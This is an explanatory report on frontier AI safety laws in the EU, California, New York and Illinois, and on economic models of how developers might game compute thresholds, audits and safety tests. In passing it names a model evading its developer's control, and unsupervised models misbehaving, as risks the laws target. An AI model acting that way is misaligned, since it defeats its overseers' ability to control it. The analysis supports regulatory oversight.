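# How AI developers respond to safety thresholds and audits set by less-informed regulators

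## What regulators ask of AI developers, and what they cannot see

The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed safety laws for developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those that run chatbots or write software. The American laws cover catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's statute, defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The other two states use the same definition. It includes risks from a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The European law covers a wider set of "systemic" risks, including disinformation and discrimination at scale. All four laws place duties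 on developers and make a public authority responsible for checking that developers fulfil them.

Most of what a regulator knows about an AI model is what the developer has sent it. The developer built the model, ran the tests and pays many of the people who can interpret the results.

### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

The developer knows things about its system and its conduct that the regulator cannot observe, which economists call information asymmetry. Part of it is hidden knowledge about the model, above all how dangerous it is. A developer may have watched an unreleased model break into well-defended software during an internal test, while the regulator has only a two-page summary or nothing. The other part is hidden action, meaning how much care the developer took. When a developer reports that its testers found no dangerous abilities, the regulator cannot see whether specialists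 spent two months trying to draw them out or two engineers ran a standard set of questions over a weekend.

A reassuring report can come from a safe model or from a careless test of a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in five has a dangerous ability. A thorough evaluation (a test of what a model can do or how it behaves) detects the ability nine times in ten, a hasty one detects it three times in ten, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is 0.02/0.82, or about 2%, if the evaluation was thorough, and 0.14/0.94, or about 15%, if it was hasty. A regulator who does not know which evaluation was done cannot tell which of these risks applies.

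Developers know more about their models than regulators do, but they are often unsure themselves what a new model can do. California's legislature wrote its reporting rules partly in case dangerous capabilities "emerge" in models. A safety claim that turns out to be wrong may therefore have been honest. The three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

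### Three kinds of threshold

Safety rules tend to hang on numbers or levels, and these do different jobs.

A scope threshold determines whether a rule applies. In AI law, it is usually an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California, New York and Illinois add a revenue threshold.

A performance threshold is a score or limit that a system must meet to comply. Exhaust limits for cars work this way. An AI equivalent would require a model to refuse 99% of requests for help with nerve agents, but none of the four laws sets such a threshold.

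A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires extra safeguards. The developer defines the threshold in its safety framework, a published document describing how the developer assesses and limits severe risks. A framework might require certain filters before the developer sells a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

A developer that wants to minimize regulatory trouble will prefer a low compute count, a high performance score and a finding that its model falls short of the capability threshold. It also has different opportunities to influence each result. The compute count is in the developer's own records, the performance score depends on who runs the test and how, and the capability finding depends on how the threshold is worded and how hard the testers tried.

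Scope thresholds are also only rough guides to danger, as the people who set them concede. The European Commission acknowledges in its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or because of scaffolding, the software other people add to a model to extend what it can do. California's legislature made a similar finding about future models from smaller companies.

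### Four laws and their sources of evidence

The EU AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. According to INNOQ's guide *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models*, the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also classify a model on other grounds. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold and may contest the classification, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, then requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Until a European technical standard exists, developers can use an approved code of practice to show compliance.

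California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a short transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. These larger developers face the same civil penalty for breaking their own framework as for failing to report an incident. The penalty clause does not cover smaller developers.

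New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs in some ways. The framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail", and developers must report incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the Act, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the office can also make rules.

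Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which repeats most of this and adds a yearly independent audit. In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether the developer or its model meets a stated requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent audit requirement in California or New York.

| Law | Scope threshold | Evidence from the developer | Evidence from an auditor | Evidence from the state | Maximum fine | Timetable |
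|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Notification, evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | None required | The Commission's own evaluations, if it opens any | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; full duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | None required | Yearly digest of incident reports, from 2027 | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
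| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | None required | Yearly digest of incident reports, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York | Annual report on compliance and internal controls | Yearly digest of incident reports, from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

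The state laws also face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they judge too burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published on 22 October, still listed all three as enacted.

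Nearly all the evidence in the table comes from the developer. Even the states' yearly digests consist largely of incidents that developers chose or felt obliged to report, although the public can also file reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts laws that rely on the developer's own documentation with one that adds independent verification.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the bill's sponsors filed in May, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents. These provisions address hidden action, meaning whether the company did what its framework promised. The amendment's list of contents for the report doesn't require the auditor to test the model,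 so the audit could leave hidden knowledge about the model's dangers largely undisclosed. The National Law Review (2026) likewise describes the signed Act's audit as a check on compliance and controls.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislature removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. The final statute requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but does not require it to hire any.

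### The case for "trust but verify"

Lawmakers had reasons for leaving so much to the developers. The fullest defence comes from *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. The study describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while late ones leave the public exposed. SB 53 tries to get around this by producing evidence first and leaving firmer rules for later. It relies on developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the grounds for it, and it gives public bodies the means to check their claims. AEI's analysis similarly concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology moves faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

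The argument about expertise has some force, because a legislature that wrote a test into statute would have to guess which abilities will matter in two years, and many of the people best placed to guess work for the developers. The field is also small. For example, one of the Carnegie study's writers has since joined the developer Anthropic, an adviser has joined its competitor OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports.

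SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It gives the state incident reports, confidential risk summaries, protected disclosures from employees and the Attorney General's power to sue. Apart from the employees' disclosures and reports from the public, these depend on documents that the developer writes. The Assembly committee acknowledges in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, so officials can mostly check a developer only against the developer's own text. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate and assess.

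Supporters can answer that this is still more than existed before. A public commitment with a penalty attached gives employees and prosecutors something definite to hold a company to. Whether that is enough depends on how honest and complete the disclosures are. If developers disclose selectively, the evidence SB 53 produces will be skewed, and so will the rules California later bases on it.

### Goodhart's law

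Any check on a developer has to measure something, and a measure can become less reliable once someone has a reason to manipulate it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the popular version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, to Strathern in 1997. The 2018 paper also retells how the authorities in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and the catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

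Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a problem that closely fits a safety regulator's situation. The regulator cares about a goal G but does not know enough to act on it directly, so it picks a proxy M and permits whatever scores at least c on M. Here c is a performance threshold in the sense given earlier. They distinguish four ways in which M and G can diverge.

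- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for luck, so the models with the best scores on a refusal test will tend to be somewhat less safe than their scores suggest.
- Extremal: a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails far outside it, as might happen if a regulator took a test that predicted harm well for chatbots and applied it to AI agents that work unsupervised for days.
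- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as it could if careful developers were once the ones who published safety frameworks and a law then made every large developer publish one.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure, as a developer would by training its model on the questions in a safety test.

The regressional variant is the mildest and the hardest to avoid. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the score (M) equals the true goal (G), here safety, plus random noise. If safety and noise both follow bell curves and vary equally from model to model, half of any lead in the score is expected to be noise, so a model that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 5 points above average in safety. A regulator who knows the size of the noise can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this variant the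 easiest to correct for that reason, and the extremal variant harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves, within its formal setting, that the harm done by optimizing for a measure depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, extra effort on the measure does nothing for the goal, so a safety test stops being informative. In the strong form, the extra effort damages the goal, and the test starts to reward the wrong models.

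Only the adversarial variant requires a developer whose aims conflict with the regulator's. The other three can occur even when everyone behaves honestly. A gap between a model's test score and its behavior in use is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that anyone set out to game the test, that is, to technically meet its target in a way that does not serve the target's purpose.

### Documented, alleged and modelled

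The evidence for claims about gaming varies widely in strength, so it helps to grade them. A behaviour is documented if a regulator, court or researcher has established it from records or measurements, or if the company has admitted it. It is alleged if a named party asserts it but nobody independent has confirmed it. It is modelled if a formal argument shows that a developer would have a reason or opportunity to do it, but nobody has observed a case.

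The Assembly committee's analysis, for instance, documents that SB 53 lost its audit requirement. A claim that a particular developer pushed for the cut to conceal poor testing would be an allegation until records supported it. The modelled comparison of the thorough and the hasty evaluation shows that care that regulators cannot see can change what a clean report is worth, but it doesn't show how careful any actual developer has been.

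Records of what a developer did rarely show why it did it. A developer whose training run ends just short of 10^26 FLOP may have wanted to stay outside the law's scope, or may have run out of money.

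## When gaming a safety target pays

Economic models can show when a developer would benefit from gaming a safety target. Economists first built such models to study employment contracts and crime, and have more recently used them to study AI supply chains. Their conclusions about AI developers come from modelling rather than documented behaviour.

### Measured and unmeasured safety

A company that must do well on one safety test may do less of the safety work the test doesn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed this problem in general terms for workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing.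 Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a 1989 newspaper report about a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

A developer can face the same choice. Let x be its effort on safety that the regulator measures, such as how reliably a model refuses a known list of dangerous requests. Let y be its effort on safety that the regulator can't measure, such as looking for ways the model might misbehave during days of unsupervised work. Suppose the total cost is

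C = ½x² + ½y² + 0.5xy

The squared terms mean that each kind of effort gets more expensive as the developer does more of it. The last term means that extra work on x raises the cost of extra work on y, as it would if the same few specialists did both.

Each unit of x earns the developer a reward p, which might be a lower risk of a fine. Each unit of y earns r, which has to come from somewhere other than the test, perhaps from fear of an accident or from the pride of the staff. The developer adds effort of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

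p = x + 0.5y

r = y + 0.5x

If p and r are both 3, the developer chooses x = 2 and y = 2. If the regulator then toughens the target so that p rises to 5 while r stays at 3, the developer moves to x ≈ 4.67 and y ≈ 0.67. Its measured effort more than doubles and its unmeasured effort falls by two-thirds, without any cheating. If p reached 6, its unmeasured effort would fall to zero.

Whether the model ends up safer depends on how much the unmeasured work matters. If a unit of each kind of work prevents the same amount of harm, the tougher target raises total safety from 4 to 5.33. If a unit of unmeasured work prevents three times as much harm as a unit of measured work, total safety falls from 8 to 6.67. The break-even point is a factor of two, which comes from the 0.5 in the last term of the cost. If the two kinds of work competed more strongly, with 0.9 in place of 0.5, raising p from just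 3 to 3.3 would cut the unmeasured work by nine-tenths. That would lower total safety if a unit of unmeasured work prevented more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a unit of measured work. Some dangers are only as well controlled as their weakest safeguard, since an attacker needs just one way in. For these, safety is the smaller of x and y, and it drops from 2 to 0.67.

The result reverses if the two kinds of effort help each other. Suppose the tools a developer builds for the required test also make it easier to look for other faults, so that the last term becomes −0.5xy. With both rewards at 3, the developer sets both x and y to 6. When p rises to 5, x rises to 8.67 and y to 7.33. A regulator setting a test would therefore want to know whether preparing for it takes staff away from other safety work or gives them tools for it. The two kinds of effort seem more likely to compete for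 staff in the weeks before a launch, when a developer can't quickly hire more specialists, than over several years.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best response to a partial measure is often a weaker incentive. In the first example, assuming the measurement is exact, the best reward for measured work is its value to the regulator minus half the value of the unmeasured work. If unmeasured work is worth more than twice as much as measured work, the best reward is negative, and the regulator would do better to discourage measured work. They use the same reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder chasing the bonus would save time by skimping on the care and attention to detail that the owner can't write into the contract.

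They also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could similarly run its open-ended safety research as a separate team whose budget doesn't depend on test results. A regulator outside the company has more influence over r. Liability for harm, whatever its cause, rewards unmeasured work without anyone measuring it beforehand. If p and r both rise to 5, the developer chooses about 3.33 of each, and neither kind of work suffers.

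### Gains and expected penalties

Some gaming breaks a rule outright, for example when a developer makes a materially false statement about a model's risks. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. In his account, people offend when they expect to get more out of it than out of other uses of their time and money. Let Y be the income from the offence, F the fine, q the chance of having to pay it, and U the value the offender places on a sum of money. The expected benefit is then

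qU(Y − F) + (1 − q)U(Y)

For a company that cares only about its average profit, gaming pays when the gain is larger than q × F, the chance of detection times the fine. With a fine of $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of detection, gaming pays if the gain is above $100,000.

The actual fines can be compared with OpenAI's revenue, which was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI takes in the amount of California's maximum fine, $1 million, every 13 minutes. The $10 million maximum that California's legislature dropped from SB 53 would equal about two hours' revenue. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, or 11 days' revenue, though less if the Commission used an earlier year with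 lower turnover. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a higher annual rate of about $50 billion, which would make California's fine even smaller relative to revenue.

Multiplying each fine by the chance of detection gives the largest gain it would deter.

| Chance of detection | Largest gain deterred by a $1 million fine | Largest gain deterred by a $1.2 billion fine |
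|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | $24 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $240 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.2 billion |

Better detection deters far more gaming when the fine is large. If an audit raised the chance of detection from 2% to 20%, the European fine would deter gaming worth up to about two days of OpenAI's revenue, while the state fine would deter only gaming worth less than three minutes of it. As the laws stand, Illinois requires an audit but sets small fines, while the EU sets large fines but doesn't require an audit.

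In Becker's model, the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity only for offenders who like taking risks, though he observes that people with experience of the courts tend to think it matters more in general. If a company is indifferent to risk, halving the chance of detection and doubling the fine leaves its behavior unchanged. Detection costs money, while a fine only transfers it, so the cheapest policy for such offenders would be very rare inspections and enormous fines. The AI laws rule that out by capping fines. Enormous fines would also frighten developers whose tests had honestly missed something, unless the courts could reliably tell them apart from dishonest ones.

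A day's revenue usually overstates what a developer gains by avoiding a day's delay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. A developer that holds back a new model also keeps selling its older ones, and some customers will buy the new model a few weeks later, so part of the revenue is only delayed. Suppose a new model would add 10% to OpenAI's revenue, or $11 million a day, and running it would cost half of that. If the company never recovered the lost sales, each day of delay would cost it $5.5 million. This is a twentieth of its daily revenue, but still more than five times the state fine. Avoiding a week's delay would gain the company about $39 million, but a chance of detection of just over 3% would be enough to make the expected European fine larger than that gain.

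A developer may risk more than the fine for one violation. The state fines apply to each violation, so a long deception could bring several, but matching one day of OpenAI's revenue would take 110 fines of $1 million. It would take 38 under the New York and Illinois laws, where later violations cost up to $3 million each. An injunction could cost much more. A court order that stopped all sales for a week, if the law allowed one, would interrupt about $770 million of revenue.

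Damage to a company's reputation could cost more than any of these. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If news of a false safety report lowered that by 0.1%, its owners would lose $1.25 billion, slightly more than the European fine. But this risk, too, deters a developer only if it expects outsiders to find out.

Because the maximum penalty is fixed, it is also a stronger financial deterrent for the smallest companies subject to the state laws' full duties than for larger ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest in that group, the $1 million maximum equals about 18 hours' revenue.

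Becker's condition is of little use for analyzing gaming that is technically legal, because the legal penalty is then zero, however good the detection. A developer that drops unmeasured safety work to improve its test score, as in the first model, may have broken no rule. Its reputation, its exposure to lawsuits after an accident, or its own standards might still hold it back.

### A safety floor that lowers safety

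Safety rules can also change the behaviour of companies they don't apply to. For many AI products, a general-purpose developer trains a model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

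The regulator announces the floors first, and the companies agree how to share the revenue. The developer then brings the model to safety level a, and the specialist raises it to the final level b. Assume that revenue equals b, the two companies split it equally, and each has a cost coefficient of 0.5. Their profits are:

Developer: 0.5b − 0.5a²

Specialist: 0.5b − 0.5(b − a)²

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.5 to whatever safety level it receives, because beyond that point another unit of safety would cost more than the specialist's half of the extra revenue. The developer knows the specialist will add 0.5 regardless, so each unit the developer contributes raises the final level by a full unit. By the same reasoning, it also contributes 0.5. The product ends up with a safety level of 1.0, and each company earns 0.375.

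Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.9. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer now knows that if it spends nothing, the specialist will have to reach 0.9 alone. The specialist would receive 0.45 in revenue and spend 0.405, leaving a small profit, so it would stay in business. The developer would earn 0.45 at no cost, more than the 0.375 it earned before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

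Only floors between 0.75 and 1.0 make the final product less safe than it would be without regulation. The developer earns half the floor if it invests nothing, so it does this only when half the floor exceeds 0.375, meaning the floor is above 0.75. With a floor of 1.0 or more, the product can't be less safe than it was without regulation. The worst floors are those just above 0.75, which reduce the product's safety by about a quarter.

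| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| None | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.595 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
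| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety, as the row for 1.20 shows, but leaves the specialist with no profit. The developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing.

Adding a floor of 0.5 for the developer solves the problem, because the developer can no longer leave everything to the specialist, and safety returns to 1.0. If the specialist's floor is 0.9, a developer floor of about 0.39 would be enough, because dropping from its usual 0.5 to that floor would save the developer less than the revenue it would lose from a less safe product. A developer floor of 0.5 works for every specialist floor that would otherwise backfire.

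In the last row, both floors are higher than the companies would choose on their own, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust a promise to do so, and the law now requires both to do it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why AI companies sometimes call for regulation. Their model shows only that this motive is possible, and a company might have many other reasons to ask for rules.

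How much of this applies to real companies depends on the model's assumptions. One is that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer leaves out. That is plausible for rude or careless answers, which a specialist can reduce with further training on its own data. It is less plausible for an AI model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen, which a company building a medical assistant may lack the access and skill to remove. The developer must also be able to predict the specialist's response, and revenue must rise with safety. Finally, both companies fully comply with the floors and the regulator measures safety perfectly, so the false reports that Becker's condition deals with cannot occur.

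The exact split of revenue matters less, because Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor on the specialist backfires whenever both companies get a share. The split does affect the range of floors that backfire. If the developer received only a fifth of the revenue, that range would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.0, because the developer would contribute less and so save less by withdrawing its contribution. They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of the game in which the companies choose a product's performance as well as its safety, and again found floors that backfired when set just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

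Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, disputes the result with a different model of the same supply chain. Several specialists compete for customers, and each negotiates a fee with the developer after the developer has invested in safety. In this model, minimum safety levels raise investment whichever side they apply to. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, a developer that has skimped on safety has a less valuable product to bargain over, whereas in the earlier model its share of the revenue was already fixed. However, Tsoy finds that strict rules reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

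Neither model is based on data from real companies, and Tsoy's explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Still, their disagreement suggests checking whether specialists can tell how safe a model is before they agree on a price, and whether they pay less for an unsafe one. If both are true, the developer has a reason to keep investing in safety even when the law regulates only its customers. The four AI laws place duties on the general-purpose developer, so this kind of backfiring is a greater concern for rules that cover only particular uses of AI.

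### The price of honest answers

A regulator could avoid many of these problems if developers told it what they know. In 1982, the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson showed that a regulator setting terms for a monopoly without knowing its costs generally has to leave a low-cost firm some extra profit, because the firm would otherwise gain by claiming that its costs were high. Economists call this extra profit an information rent.

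Suppose a regulator wants safety work from two developers and has to cover their costs to keep them in the market. One can do a unit of work for $1 million and the other needs $2 million, but the regulator doesn't know which is which. If it offers each developer $20 million for 10 units, the cheaper one makes a $10 million profit. Asking about costs won't help, because the cheaper developer will also claim to need $2 million per unit.

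The regulator can do better by offering a choice between 10 units for $16 million and 6 units for $12 million. The cheaper developer makes $6 million either way, so a slightly higher payment for 10 units would make it prefer the first offer. The expensive developer would lose $4 million on the first offer and breaks even on the second. The regulator cuts the information rent from $10 million to $6 million and learns which developer is which, but it gets four fewer units of work from the expensive one.

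Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended this approach to firms whose spending the regulator can observe but whose effort it can't. Their solution is also a menu of contracts. An efficient firm picks a fixed payment and keeps whatever it saves, while a less efficient one picks a contract that reimburses more of its costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention Laffont and Tirole's related result that concern for quality helps explain why buyers agree to reimburse costs. A supplier that keeps every dollar it saves has a reason to spend less on things the buyer can't check, much like the developer that neglects unmeasured safety.

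AI regulators don't pay developers for safety work, so a menu would have to offer something else, such as a lighter duty. For example, a regulator might let each developer choose between standard safeguards that cost $20 million and an outside inspection that costs $5 million. If the inspectors find a dangerous ability, repairs and lost sales cost the developer another $50 million. A developer that privately puts the chance of that at 10% expects the inspection to cost $10 million in all, so it chooses the inspection. One that puts the chance at 50% expects a cost of $30 million, so it chooses the safeguards. The $10 million that the first developer expects to save is the advantage the regulator gives up, and each developer's choice reveals something about its beliefs.

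The menu stops working if the inspectors aren't good enough. If they missed nine out of ten dangerous abilities, the second developer would expect the inspection to cost only $7.5 million. It would then choose the inspection too, and probably end up with neither the safeguards nor the repairs.

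## Staying out of scope: compute, revenue and self-classification

A developer that stays outside a safety law avoids all the duties it imposes. The developer might train a smaller model, count its compute more narrowly, or decide that the law's definitions do not describe it. A smaller model may be safer, but counting compute more narrowly does not change the model.

### The pull of the line

Suppose that coming under a law costs a developer a fixed amount K for lawyers, reports and a safety framework, however far its model is above the line. Call the scope threshold T, and call the compute the developer would use without the law C. If it trains with T instead of C, it loses some profit. Small departures from the best plan usually cost little and large ones cost a lot, so take the loss to be

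½k(C − T)²

where k sets how sharply profit falls. The developer does better by shrinking its model to T when this loss is smaller than K, which is the case when

C − T < √(2K/k)

If we measure compute in units of 10^25 FLOP, the American threshold of 10^26 is T = 10. If K is $10 million and k is $5 million, the square root is 2, so a developer that would otherwise use between 10 and 12 units will stop at 10. For a developer that wanted 10.5 units, stopping at 10 sacrifices only $625,000 of profit and saves $10 million. A developer that wanted 50 units would sacrifice $4 billion by stopping at 10, so it pays the $10 million instead.

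The model predicts bunching, meaning that an unusually large number of companies will sit just on the favourable side of the line. It also predicts a gap between 10 and 12, where their AI models would otherwise have been. A law that cost four times as much to comply with would double the width of the gap. Developers far above the line are likely to ignore the line. Most developers that already have one AI model in scope are also likely to ignore it, because they have already written a framework and would save only the extra cost of covering another model.

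### Car makers and the gas guzzler tax

Economists call a jump in cost at a threshold a notch, and they have measured how companies respond to notches. The United States, for example, taxes inefficient passenger cars in steps. The tax is zero for cars rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or better and $1,000 for cars rated just below that. It rises in ten further steps to $7,700 for cars rated below 12.5.

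Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers manipulated their ratings precisely enough to land just on the cheaper side of these steps. They found the same behaviour around the fuel-economy labels that new cars must carry. The labels show whole numbers, so a small improvement can raise the displayed rating from 29 to 30.

The public gains very little from such a change. Over 12,000 miles, a car that gets 22.5 miles per gallon burns about 2.4 gallons less than one that gets 22.4, but a carmaker that sells 20,000 cars at the higher figure saves $20 million in tax. This can be legal, and retuning an engine to reach 22.5 does improve the car slightly.

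The car study had advantages that a study of AI developers would lack. Fuel-economy ratings are official and precise to a fraction of a mile per gallon, and the tax has eleven steps where researchers can look for cars clustering. AI law has only one compute threshold in Europe and one in the American states, and developers work out for themselves whether they are above it.

### Counting the compute

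A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data (pretraining), then trains it further on narrower material or with rewards for good answers (post-training, which includes fine-tuning). If a developer uses 9×10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 2×10^25 for post-training, the total is 1.1×10^26, so the model is above the American threshold only if post-training counts.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would probably not have covered this model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) read the bill as counting fine-tuning only when the starting model was already above the compute threshold. SB 53 closed that gap by adding the compute from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so the example model is in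 scope.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a different rule for a federal order that was then in force. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, so that regulators would not have to track every small adjustment. The figure comes from a scaling law, an empirical formula linking compute to performance. To cut a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest improvement they considered statistically reliable, a developer must multiply its compute by

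0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or add 14.4%, which they round up. In the example, post-training is 22% of pretraining, so it would count under this rule too. Had it been 1.3×10^25, or 14%, the developer would have been out of scope under their rule and in scope under SB 53, with a total of 1.03×10^26.

The 15% rule has a weakness because the scaling law describes general pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. SB 53's plain sum is harder to dispute, and a developer has the records to calculate it.

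Even a simple calculation of training compute depends on estimates. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. Suppose a developer plans to run 32,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. It would estimate 1.05×10^26 FLOP if it expects the chips to achieve 42% of their peak, and 9.5×10^25 if it expects 38%. Both percentages are reasonable guesses before training starts, but they put the run on opposite sides of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

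The Commission accepts a reported compute figure if, in the developer's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of it. A model that used 1.3×10^25 FLOP could therefore appear in an honest report as 1.0×10^25, which does not exceed the European threshold. Developers must document their assumptions and keep monitoring their compute use if the first estimate falls below the threshold. The tolerance is meant for honest uncertainty, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a developer had chosen a low estimate to avoid regulation.

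### Seven accounting principles

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, set out rules that would leave less room for convenient answers:

1. Count all the money and compute the developer spends on the project, including work that never reaches the final model.
2. Leave out open models and data that others have released for free.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and does not make the model more capable.
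4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one brings the model into scope.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

They point out that the second principle needs an exception, because a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and treat it as a free resource. They suggest counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

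California did nearly the opposite of what the sixth principle recommends. SB 53's full duties apply only to developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one. If exceeding either threshold were enough to trigger the duties, a developer would have to stay below both. Casper and colleagues chose cost and compute because a developer can trade one for the other, for instance by paying people to write training data instead of generating it with a model.

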